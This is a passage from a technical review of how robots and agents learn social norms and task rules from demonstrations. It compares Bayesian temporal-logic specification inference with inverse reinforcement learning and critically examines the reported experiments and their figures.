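A prior that favours some formulas over others can address the first of these problems. Shah, Kamath and colleagues proposed one in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), together with a likelihood that needs no model of the environment. Their running example is a person laying a dinner table. Each candidate formula joins clauses of three kinds with "and":

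| Template | Formula | At the dinner table |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G τ | The person's wrists never come too close to the centrepiece. |
| Eventually | π → F ω | If the meal calls for a bowl, the bowl ends up in its place. |
| Order | π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) | If the meal calls for a large plate, the small plate does not go down before it. |

Here τ is something that should stay true, ω means that a step is complete, and π is a condition for the step to be necessary. The designer supplies the propositions, the labelling function and the list of possible steps, so the learner only has to work out which clauses belong in the formula. The order template uses U, so in the shop example it could produce (¬exit) U paid but not (¬exit) W paid.

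The prior includes each "always" and "eventually" clause with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. For the order clauses, Shah and colleagues offer three priors:

- **One chain.** Every step has a place in a single sequence, and all sequences are equally probable.
- **Several chains.** The program shuffles the steps and then cuts the sequence after each step with a probability of 0.3. Order matters within a piece but not between pieces.
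- **A forest.** The program adds shuffled steps one at a time. A new step either starts its own tree or joins an existing one, with larger trees more likely to attract it. Each step must come before everything that branches from it, but separate branches can go in any order.

With three dishes, the second prior gives a single unbroken chain a probability of 0.7², or 0.49, split equally among the six possible sequences, or about 0.08 each. The probability that no order matters is 0.3², or 0.09, so the learner starts with a probability of 0.91 that some order matters.

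A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula. As a shortcut, the likelihood treats all combinations as equally probable by chance, so a random agent would satisfy the formula with probability 1/2^N. Each demonstration that satisfies the formula therefore counts 2^N times as much as it would for a formula with no clauses. In the café, this would mean treating every clause as a norm that forbids five of the ten seats.

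The assumption that each clause has an even chance of being satisfied by accident is sometimes far off. People would keep their wrists away from a centrepiece by accident much more than half the time. Order clauses also overlap, which gives long chains too much credit. "Large plate, small plate, bowl" counts as three clauses, because the large plate also has to come before the bowl, so it gets a factor of eight per demonstration, although a random order of the three would be right one time in six. A chain of all eight pieces has 28 clauses and gets a factor of about 268 million, although the true chance of a random order being right is 1 in 40,320.

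Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that gives the same value to every formula a demonstration satisfies. In a simulated navigation task, it favoured simple formulas that fit every demonstration but constrained behaviour very little. The 2^N likelihood was better at recovering the whole specification. Under both likelihoods, a violation makes a formula less probable but doesn't rule it out. They set the penalty so that one violation cancels four satisfying demonstrations.

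There are too many formulas to score them all, so the program uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits formulas roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Drawing 10,000 samples took about 10 minutes for five demonstrations and 90 minutes for fifty.

### Seventy-one dinner tables

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), six participants laid the table 71 times while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and the eight pieces. The true specification required them to avoid the centrepiece, put down whichever pieces the meal called for, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

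With the several-chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable at every training set size. The forest prior added ordering constraints that did not exist. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon.

Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke this false rule. By the paper's weighting, four violations cancel sixteen satisfying demonstrations, which leaves plenty of evidence for the rule. But the likelihood treats the demonstrations as independent, although they came from only six people. A few participants who always reach for the fork first can produce dozens of recordings that agree, even if there is no rule about forks.

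The main result is a similarity of over 90 per cent between the inferred and true specifications. This figure is the number of clauses the two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. It gives every clause the same weight, so a missing ban on touching the centrepiece would lower the score about as much as an extra rule about forks.

The 2019 version also learns from demonstrations labelled unacceptable. A formula with N clauses can fail in 2^N − 1 ways, so such a demonstration has a likelihood proportional to 2^N/(2^N − 1) under any formula it breaks. This factor is 2 for one clause and about 1.03 for five. An unacceptable demonstration therefore barely distinguishes between long formulas that it breaks, and mainly counts against formulas that it satisfies.

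Shah and colleagues tested this version on 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had marked as achieving or failing each of three objectives. On exercises held out from training, the learned formulas had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88. Neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48, but they were a weak baseline because they ended up predicting whichever outcome was more common.

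An advantage of the formulas was that people could read them. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. Its formula included that limit, but also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which has nothing to do with losses, because the two had tended to occur together. An expert could delete the weapons requirement, but a similar correction is harder to make to a neural network.

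### Acting on an uncertain posterior

A robot with a posterior over formulas still needs a way to choose its actions when the formulas disagree. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) compares four criteria. The robot can satisfy the most likely formula and ignore the rest. It can satisfy as many formulas as possible, regardless of their probabilities. It can minimise regret by maximising the total probability of the formulas it satisfies minus that of the formulas it breaks. Or it can keep only the most probable formulas, stopping when their total probability reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the risk it accepts.

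Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to "place the bowl" and 0.3 to "place the bowl, but only after the plate". Placing only the bowl satisfies the first formula and violates the second, for a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both, for a score of 1. A robot that minimises regret will therefore place the plate first, even though it assigns that requirement a probability of only 0.3.

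For the main test, Shah and colleagues used the posterior from 30 of the dinner-table demonstrations. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most likely. They trained a simulated robot under three of the policies, one of them at two risk levels, and ran each version 20,000 times.

| Policy | Formulas used | Runs that broke the true specification | Different placement orders |
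|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Most probable formulas, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Most probable formulas, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely formula only | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The single most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, and the robot that used only that formula failed in half of its runs. On a physical arm, that version failed in 8 of 20 runs, while the other three versions never failed. This is strong evidence for keeping the whole distribution, or at least its most probable formulas. With δ at 0.3, the three formulas the robot used did not include the true one, but the robot still almost always behaved correctly, presumably because together they included the missing constraint.

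The last column shows how much caution limited the robot's choices. The minimum-regret robot used fewer than a third of the 6,720 acceptable orders for the eight pieces, because it was also obeying rules that nobody had made. It also needed much more computation. The automaton for the 25 formulas had 3,025 states, and pairing these with the 256 possible states of the table gave a product MDP with 774,400 states.

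### Asking about doubtful cases

The robot can get rid of some of these phantom rules by asking the teacher for feedback. In Shah, Wadhwania and Shah's *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), the robot performs the task in a way whose probability of being acceptable is as close as possible to 0.5, and the teacher says whether it was acceptable. In the bowl example, the robot would place only the bowl, which it considers acceptable with probability 0.7. Placing the plate first would teach it nothing, because both formulas allow that. If the teacher accepts the bowl alone, the rule about the plate loses almost all its probability.

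Shah and colleagues compared this method with two others, using 200 randomly chosen specifications for each number of queries from one to six. Every learner began with two demonstrations. One then chose its own queries, one queried random behaviour, and one received more demonstrations instead. The learner that chose its queries ended up closest to the true specification.

The learner that saw only demonstrations was about as certain as the one that asked good questions, but it settled on less accurate formulas. The researchers suggest that several identical demonstrations lead it to favour an over-strict formula that happens to fit them all. The size principle makes this worse, because each repetition adds support for every superfluous clause. An acceptable performance that breaks such a clause would count against it, but a demonstrator with regular habits may never provide one.

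They also had 27 people each teach a real robot with two demonstrations and three queries. Twenty-one taught it to set out five objects. The other six taught it a task in which the cutlery was optional and the small plate forbidden. The robot made no mistakes in its test runs, but the true formula was the most probable one for only 14 of the 21 people in the first group and 2 of the 6 in the second. Faultless runs are weak evidence that a robot has learned the right rule, since a robot with unnecessary rules can still lay the table correctly every time.

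This way of asking has a drawback for social norms, because the robot has to perform the act it is unsure about in front of its teacher. That is fine when the task involves a bowl, but for theft it is safer to describe cases to the teacher, as the 2026 work on distinguishing queries does.

### Separating a norm from a preference

All these methods would struggle to distinguish a duty from a shared preference. The fork-first habit at the dinner table shows why it matters who provides the evidence, and a small calculation makes this precise.

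Suppose 30 per cent of customers always return their baskets to the stack because they like to, and the rest always do so if a norm requires it and never otherwise. The robot gives the norm a prior of 0.1. A returned basket is 1/0.3 times as probable with the norm as without it, so seeing one raises the posterior to 0.27. If the same customer returns a basket on four more visits, the posterior stays at 0.27, since the first visit already showed that either this customer likes doing it or the norm exists. But if five different customers return their baskets, the ratio is (1/0.3)^5, or about 411, and the posterior is 0.98.

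The robot can distinguish a norm from a preference by assuming that the norm applies to everyone and that each person has their own desires. This fails if nearly everyone has the same desire. If 95 per cent of customers liked returning baskets, seeing five different customers do so would raise the posterior probability of the norm only from 0.1 to 0.13. The failure is more dangerous if the robot wrongly believes that the desire is rare, because it will then mistake a popular habit for a rule.

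Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked whether people reason this way. They gave 200 Americans two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching, can then either say nothing or ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches.

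Some participants estimated the inputs to Bayes' rule, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray given a certain desire, with or without a norm. Others saw what Bailey and Casey did and estimated how likely it was that the norm existed. Tan and Ong applied Bayes' rule to the first group's estimates and compared the results with the second group's answers, using several theories of how norms and desires lead to action.

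| Theory | Correlation, trays | Correlation, litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires are independent, and both affect actions | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants combined evidence from both characters. Seeing Bailey leave the tray made them think a norm less likely, but if Casey then objected, they thought it more likely again. A reprimand is good evidence of a norm because the first person's tastes do not easily explain it.

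Tan and Ong favour the first theory, in which norms act both on desires and directly on actions. The participants' ingredient estimates support it, because participants thought a norm would change what people want and would also change what people do when their wants stay the same. The correlations are less decisive. In the tray story, the preferred theory did no better than one without norms. The result for littering is clearer, probably because the norm there conflicts with what people want, so the theories make different predictions.

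Before anyone in the story had acted, many participants were already sure that the norm existed, which left little room for learning. The study also measures agreement with average human judgment. It supports the idea that people treat norms as shared constraints, but it cannot show how often that assumption leads a learner to the true norm.

### Sixty-eight candidate norms

Oldenburg and Tan (2024) tested that in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, using artificial agents whose norms the experimenters knew. Their setting is a Markov game, an MDP in which several agents act at once, each with its own reward. The agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly when the nearby river is dirty. Each agent has its own territory and an appearance that marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

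A prohibition in this system names a type of action and an effect that the action must not have, such as moving onto a square with apples in somebody else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, when the river is more than 30 per cent dirty, a cleaner has 20 steps to clean it. An agent normally plans to collect apples while obeying the prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to planning for that obligation's goal.

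A learner assumes that the agents it watches all know the norms and follow them while pursuing their own rewards. It calculates how valuable each action would be for an agent, with and without a candidate norm, and takes the probability of an action to be proportional to exp(value). Breaking a norm carries a penalty of 1, equal to the reward for an apple, so an immediate violation reduces an action's weight to about 37 per cent of what it would have been. If an agent passes up a ripe apple on someone else's land, that is good evidence of a norm, because the agent's own reward favours taking the apple.

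The 68 candidate norms could form about 3 × 10^20 sets, far too many to compare. The learner therefore updates the probability of each norm separately, as though it were the only one. Each probability starts at 0.05, and the learner obeys a norm once its probability reaches 0.95.

In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who practised five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps. The researchers say that methods that learn from punishment without a model of the environment need millions. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, which reached an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers have to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples, and they often failed, so the newcomer concluded that there was no such duty.

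The newcomer also learned many norms that the others did not have. Recall is the share of the real norms that it adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted norms that were real:

| Share of the 300 steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.83 |

By the end, the learner had adopted roughly 13 norms, of which about four were real. More observation improved recall but lowered precision. When the experienced agents practised only one norm, precision ended at 0.06.

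Some of these extra norms do little harm. If cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty, they will generally seem to follow a rule about 35 or 40 per cent too, and the candidate list contains a separate norm for each level. Because the learner updates each norm separately, the same behaviour counts as evidence for every overlapping norm. Considering the norms together would let it account for the evidence for the others using the 30 per cent norm.

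Other errors are more serious. The learner inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the cleaners were doing their job. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". As with the café's draughty seats, something other than a norm kept the agents from doing what the inferred norm prohibits, and the learner's model of normless behaviour left it out.

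The researchers then gave the agents limited lifespans, replacing each one that died with a novice. The prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because every novice had five others to learn from. The obligations faded even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because they applied to particular roles, so a novice often had just one older agent to watch. The agents also chose again every ten steps which of their uncertain norms to follow, and could abandon a duty halfway through, which left the next novice even less to observe.

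In the last experiment, three learners started with no norms to copy. Each sometimes tried out a norm it thought might exist. The others assumed that everyone already knew the norms, so they took this as evidence that the norm existed, and the group came to agree on a set of norms without any punishment. Many of these norms were useless, such as one that forbade agents to move while facing east. The paper lists that norm as emerging in 0.46% of cases, but with 13 runs this must mean 46%, or six runs.

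Assuming that norms are shared lets a newcomer learn quickly from people who have norms, but it also lets a group of newcomers convince each other of norms that nobody started with. The uniform prior contributed to this problem because it made a ban on moving while facing east as probable as a ban on taking other people's apples. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could provide a better prior. It would presumably make the ban on moving while facing east much less probable, but this would also slow down learning in a community whose norms really are strange.

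## Why a formula might transfer better than a reward function

Four arguments suggest that a learned norm will transfer to new settings better as a formula than as a reward function. They concern memory, ambiguity, scale and composition.

### Memory

The argument from memory has three premises:

- Some norms make the right action depend on what happened earlier.
- Every Markovian reward has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.
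- IRL, in its usual form, returns a Markovian reward.

An agent that learns through IRL will therefore break such norms wherever the current state omits the relevant history. A formula's automaton tracks that history in any environment with the same propositions.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simulated care robot, which should give care exactly when the patient's last signal asked for it. The state records three facts: whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the patient is now giving consent, and whether the patient is now withdrawing it. Each signal arrives with probability 0.1 per step, and the two never coincide, so there are six states. The norm is

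G ((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven))).

In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. IRL then learned a reward with one weight for each state, and an agent acted on that reward for another 30 runs of 30 steps. In every trial, the agent chose the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care the patient wanted.

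The researchers attribute the failure to missing memory, because the state does not include the patient's last signal. But the state does include the robot's last action, which is enough to follow the norm. A robot that starts care when the patient consents, stops when the patient withdraws consent, and otherwise repeats its last action will always obey the norm, and this policy depends only on the current state. A Markovian reward of 1 for each of those choices would make the policy optimal.

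The experiment excluded that reward by attaching rewards only to states. The robot's action determines whether the next state records care, but doesn't affect the next signal. Any reward on states therefore makes the same action best in all six states, or makes both actions equally good. A robot that always gives care, or never does, is wrong about half the time on average, which fits the reported range. The result shows a limit of rewards on states, but supporting the broader claim about Markovian rewards requires an example like the shop, where the state records only the customer's location. Still, repeating the last action is an unreliable substitute for memory. If the robot accidentally fails to give care once, it will keep withholding care until the next signal, while an automaton that tracks the signals would correct the mistake one step later.

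The researchers also did not show their own method recovering the consent norm. They say norm inference could find it "in principle" but would take a long time. The formula has 15 symbols, and the genetic search had already failed to return the five-symbol norm in CleaningWorld.

Ordinary IRL can learn the norm if the designer adds the patient's last signal to the state. But Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer who knows which part of the past to add practically knows the norm already. Since storing the whole past is impractical, the agent needs to learn what to remember while it learns the norm, as it does in norm inference. They concede that other mechanisms could allow this, such as a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next in its internal state, though people would find it harder to interpret.

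In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, which fall between formulas and reward functions. A reward machine is an automaton that reads which propositions are true at each step, as a formula's automaton does, but it also attaches a reward to each transition. In the shop, the machine could start in "not yet paid" and move to "paid" at the till, with a reward of −10 for leaving without paying and 1 for leaving after paying. Given the same labels, it would transfer to a new floor plan as easily as (¬exit) W paid does. The same group later showed that an agent can learn such machines from experience. The argument from memory therefore supports learning an automaton, whether or not its transitions carry rewards.

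### Formulas for a demonstrator without norms

The consent test is part of a larger argument that Kasenberg and colleagues call a "normative wager". An observer often cannot tell whether a demonstrator is following a norm or maximising a reward. They assume that IRL works for reward-driven demonstrators, but take the consent test to show that IRL can fail for norm-governed ones. Norm inference is therefore the safer choice if it works tolerably well even when the demonstrator is not following a norm.

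Their second experiment tested that condition in 50 random four-by-four grids. Each cell's reward came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and moves had a 20 per cent chance of not going as intended. The demonstrator computed the best policy for these rewards and gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. Norm inference used one proposition per cell and returned the formulas that best traded off fit against brevity. An agent then planned to satisfy each formula.

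In many cases the agent earned about as much reward as the demonstrator, but in others it earned less. The paper shows these results in a scatter plot and gives no average. The agent probably did well where the best plan was to walk to one valuable cell and stay there, which the formula "always be in this cell" describes well. Such a formula cannot express that one neighbouring cell is slightly better than another, which matters when the agent often slips.

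The test supports the modest claim that a formula can describe behaviour even when the demonstrator was not following one. It included no IRL learner for comparison, and the agent acted in the same grid where it had watched the demonstrator. The paper does not test norm inference from a norm-governed demonstrator, which is the most important of the wager's four combinations of learner and demonstrator for social norms.

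### Ambiguity

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer better than policies. This is true of the demonstrator's actual reward. But IRL may return a different reward that explains the same behaviour, and some of these alternatives stop working when the dynamics change.

Many of them arise through potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

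R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The first step of a run, from s₀ to s₁, adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total. The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. The best policy under R is therefore also the best under R′, and we cannot tell from demonstrations of it which reward the demonstrator has.

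Suppose a customer in a shop is at a junction between two passages. The left one leads to the exit and the right one ends at a wall. The true reward is 1 for leaving the shop and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let Φ be the discounted reward a customer can still earn from each place: 0.9 at the junction, 1 in the left passage, 0.81 in the right passage and 0 outside.

| Action | Result in the old shop | True reward | Shaped reward |
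|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the junction | left passage | 0 | 0 |
| Right at the junction | right passage | 0 | −0.171 |
| Forward in the left passage | exit | 1 | 0 |
| Back in the left passage | junction | 0 | −0.19 |
| Forward in the right passage | wall, no movement | 0 | −0.081 |
| Back in the right passage | junction | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the customer turns left and leaves. Suppose the shopkeeper then walls up the left passage and opens an exit at the end of the right one. With the true reward, the customer turns right and leaves. With the reward in the last column, the customer turns left and keeps walking into the wall forever, because only that incurs no penalty.

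The problem comes from storing the shaped reward by action, which makes its values depend on the old layout. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies for any transition probabilities. This holds if the learner keeps the term γΦ(s′) and evaluates it at the state the agent actually reaches. In the new shop, turning right and leaving would then total 0, while turning left and staying at the wall would total −0.9. This can still fail if the discount factor changes, because the terms no longer cancel.

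*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that an unrestricted learner tends to learn the harmful version. The reward it learns for an action approaches the action's advantage, which measures how the action compares with the optimal policy in the training environment. The last column of the table is a reward of this kind.

Their remedy, adversarial IRL, trains a discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the agent's, while the agent learns to make its moves harder to distinguish. The discriminator's score contains the expression g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), in which h can absorb the shaping. In the new environment, the agent trains only on g, a reward that depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments g equals the true reward up to a constant, if the true reward also depends only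 on the state and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only the version with state rewards consistently reached the goal. *f-IRL* (2020) recovers rewards of the same kind without a separate network for the shaping.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all dynamics, as the care robot's reward did. Such a reward cannot directly express a norm about an action, such as a ban on pushing people, or about the order of events, such as "no exit before payment". It can express these norms only after someone adds the last action or an automaton to the state.

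Demonstrations from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity about which reward explains the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often but not always. They prove that such a demonstrator's behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for two environments. In effect, adding a constant must be the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in both.

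These results assume that the learner knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses an example to show how much this assumption matters. The demonstrators prefer one of two states. Their actions have no effect in the first environment, and only one action has an effect, a very small one, in the second. The exact condition holds, but the demonstrators behave almost at random, so a reward with its sign reversed, which penalises the preferred state, explains both of them almost perfectly. An agent with that reward performs very badly in a third environment where actions matter.

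Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that two sufficiently different environments are enough to learn a transferable reward, even from a limited number of demonstrations, and that one is enough if the dynamics change only slightly. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. It first goes through the available environments in turn, then picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They report that this needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods for an equally transferable reward. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

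Formulas are ambiguous too. Three of Kasenberg and Scheutz's 20 action-based runs in CleaningWorld returned G F (roomClean ∨ dock), which means that, at every point, the room will eventually be clean or the robot will eventually dock. This formula scored −75.158, slightly better than the −75.106 of the norm that had generated the behaviour (lower is better). Yet a robot could satisfy it by docking repeatedly while the room stays dirty.

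More demonstrations of the same kind do not always help. If every path to the exit passes the till, a formula learner cannot distinguish (¬exit) W paid (no exit before paying) from "always true". It needs demonstrations from a second floor plan, just as a reward learner needs a second environment. As with the air-combat formulas, a person can at least read G F (roomClean ∨ dock) and delete "∨ dock", whereas a flaw in a shaped reward is much harder to see.

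### Scale

Suppose a short cut through a staff-only storeroom is worth 0.5 to customers, but none of them takes it. A robot learning a reward function from their behavior could explain this with a penalty of 1 for entering the storeroom. If its next task gives a reward of 5 for using the short cut, the robot will go through, for a net gain of 4.

The customers' behaviour shows only that the penalty is above 0.5, so penalties of 1 and 100 explain it equally well. The units are also arbitrary, because multiplying both the task reward and the penalty by ten would not change the behaviour. The learned penalty therefore has meaning only relative to the reward the customers were pursuing, and the reward in the next task has its own units.

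A hard constraint avoids this problem. The robot chooses the highest-reward policy among those that satisfy G ¬storeroom, so it stays out of the storeroom whether the reward for the task is 5 or 5,000.

Some norms, however, should give way when enough is at stake. If the 5 stands for reaching a customer who is bleeding, most people would want the robot to use the storeroom. The penalty allows this only by luck, and the hard constraint forbids it until somebody adds an exception.

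A hard constraint also gives no guidance when the robot cannot comply. Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm conflict as a situation where the probability of satisfying all the norms is zero. Every policy then has the same probability, zero, so maximising it does not help the robot choose between them. Such conflicts arise easily. In their three-by-three grid, one norm requires the agent to be in the good cell at every step, but the agent starts in another cell, so it has broken the norm before it moves.

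Their answer is to minimise a weighted sum of violation costs, and the weights bring back the question of scale. If the weight on reaching the good cell is 1, the agent's route depends on the weight on avoiding the bad cell:

| Weight on avoidance | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| below about 1.82 | goes straight through the bad cell |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | tries to pass through the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | goes round by the right-hand edge |
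| above 14 | gives up on the good cell |

These thresholds are specific to this grid, so a learned set of weighted norms needs much the same calibration in other environments as a learned reward. It keeps one advantage if the agent follows the scheme that Arnold and colleagues propose, in which task reward only decides between actions that satisfy the norms equally well. The weights then determine how the agent trades one norm off against another, and a higher task reward cannot lead it to violate a norm.

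### Composition

An agent may learn two norms at different times and then have to follow both. If the norms are formulas, they can be joined with "and", and a run complies with the result exactly when it complies with both parts. Reward functions are usually added instead, so enough of one reward makes up for a loss of the other. The sum fixes how much is enough, although neither set of demonstrations contained any evidence about that amount.

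Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a grid of coloured tiles. It must reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava. If it steps on blue water, it must also step on a brown drying tile before it recharges. The robot already has the first requirement as a formula, and a person gives five demonstrations to convey the second. From 930 candidates, the program picked

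H ((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown))

in about 95 seconds. H means "at every step so far", P "at some step so far" and S "since". The formula therefore requires a robot that recharges after touching water to have dried off and stayed out of the water since then. This was the intended rule, and joining it to the first formula took no tuning.

For comparison, they removed the water and drying tiles and used a standard form of IRL to learn a reward for recharging and avoiding lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, the reward produced a safe route. They then removed one charging tile, and the same reward and discount factor sent the robot through the lava.

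An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the discount factor is 0.69 per step, reaching a charger is worth 1, and touching lava carries a penalty of 0.4. A route that crosses one lava tile at step 1 and reaches a charger at step 2 is worth 0.69² − 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.20. A safe route to a charger at step 3 is worth 0.69³, or about 0.33, so the robot avoids the lava. If that charger is removed and the next safe one is at step 8, the safe route is worth only about 0.05, and the robot crosses the lava even though the penalty hasn't changed.

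The comparison gives the formula one advantage, because the researchers wrote "never touch lava" into the robot's first formula by hand, whereas IRL had to learn to avoid lava from demonstrations. They did not report running a planner with the joined formula in the altered grid. They argue that any run that satisfies the formula avoids lava by definition, which is correct but assumes that the planner finds such a run. They acknowledge that a different discount factor would fix the behaviour the reward produces, but object that retuning by hand defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

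A defender of rewards can also point out that they don't have to be combined by addition. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) itself describes its specifications as Boolean non-Markovian rewards. Such a reward is 1 if the whole run complies and 0 if it does not, and joining two specifications with "and" means taking the lower of their values. The advantage in composition comes from scoring whole runs as pass or fail, and a designer could build a reward that does the same.

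Pass-or-fail scoring has its own weakness when an agent can satisfy two norms separately but not together. Suppose the only remaining charger lies behind a band of lava. The robot can recharge or avoid lava, but not both, so every run scores 0. A robot that only maximises this score is indifferent between waiting on a safe tile and wading through the lava without ever recharging. If the score were instead a sum of rewards for each norm, any penalty on lava would rank waiting above wading.

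A planner can at least detect the conflict before the robot moves by checking whether any policy has a chance of satisfying the joined formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that their two requirements are compatible in their grid. Compatibility depends on the layout as well as the norms, so the planner has to repeat the check in each new environment.

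## What transfer experiments show

If these arguments are right, an agent with a learned formula should behave better in a new environment than an agent with a learned reward. Few experiments have tested this, and they differ in what they transfer: action values, a formula, a policy that can follow many formulas, or a numerical constraint that involves no logic.

### A formula and a table of values

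Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, study pairs of similar tasks. In their first case study, a robot on a nine-by-nine grid has to reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 time units, and then reach a yellow region. In the second task, the regions are elsewhere and the stay lasts 5 time units. In both tasks, the robot isn't told where the regions are, and after 40 time units it receives 100 if it has completed the task and −10 if it hasn't.

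The robot first explores each task by trial and error for 10,000 episodes. A program labels the well-rewarded runs as good (46 in the first task, 19 in the second) and 200 of the others as bad. It then searches for a formula that classifies at least 95 per cent of these runs correctly. The formulas are written in metric interval temporal logic, which puts time limits on "always" and "eventually". The search also favours formulas with high information gain, which for a formula φ is −log P(φ) / L, where P(φ) is the probability that a random run of length L satisfies φ. A formula satisfied by 1 in 100 random runs has twice the information gain of a formula satisfied by 1 in 10.

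For the two tasks, the program found

F_[1,15] G_[0,4] green ∧ F_[21,39] yellow and
F_[5,18] G_[0,5] green ∧ F_[24,39] yellow.

These formulas have the same temporal operators in the same arrangement, though their regions and time limits can differ. Xu and Topcu call this structural equivalence. A target task is "logically transferable" from a source task if formulas that fit the two sets of runs are structurally equivalent, or if the target's formula joins several structural equivalents of the source's formula with "or".

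Under this definition, tasks need only be similar in form. "Pay within 15 time units, then leave between 21 and 39" has the same structure as "leave within 15 time units, then pay between 21 and 39", so the thief's task counts as logically transferable from the honest customer's.

Each formula becomes an automaton with clocks. For each combination of its own position, the automaton's state and the clock readings, the robot learns the value of each action, meaning the total reward it can expect afterwards. To transfer these values, the program matches each combination in the new task with one at the same stage of the old task. For example, if the robot is two squares left of the new green region and has not yet reached it, the program copies the values from two squares left of the old green region.

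Xu and Topcu compared four learners, averaging over ten runs:

| What the robot had | Episodes to reach the best policy, first case study | Second case study |
|---|---|---|
| A record of its last five states | 834,590 | not within 2 million |
| A less informative formula | not within 2 million | not within 2 million |
| The informative formula | 13,850 | about 6,000 |
| The informative formula and values from the source task | 2,220 | about 6,000 |

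The reported gains are up to one order of magnitude from the formula and up to another from the copied values. In the first case study, the formula reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 60, and the copied values reduced it by a further factor of six.

But the program inferred the formula behind the first gain from runs in the target task, and took only the arrangement of operators from the source task. Xu and Topcu did not test whether it would have found the same formula without that help. The factor of 60 therefore mostly shows the benefit of remembering the right things instead of the last five states. Only the smaller gain clearly comes from the source task. For that gain, the program transferred a table of values and used the formulas to match up the two grids.

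The smaller gain also depends on which episodes are counted. The 2,220 figure cannot include the 10,000 exploration episodes that the inference needed. If the 13,850 figure also excludes them, the full totals are 12,220 and 23,850, so copying the values saved about half the episodes, before counting the training in the source task.

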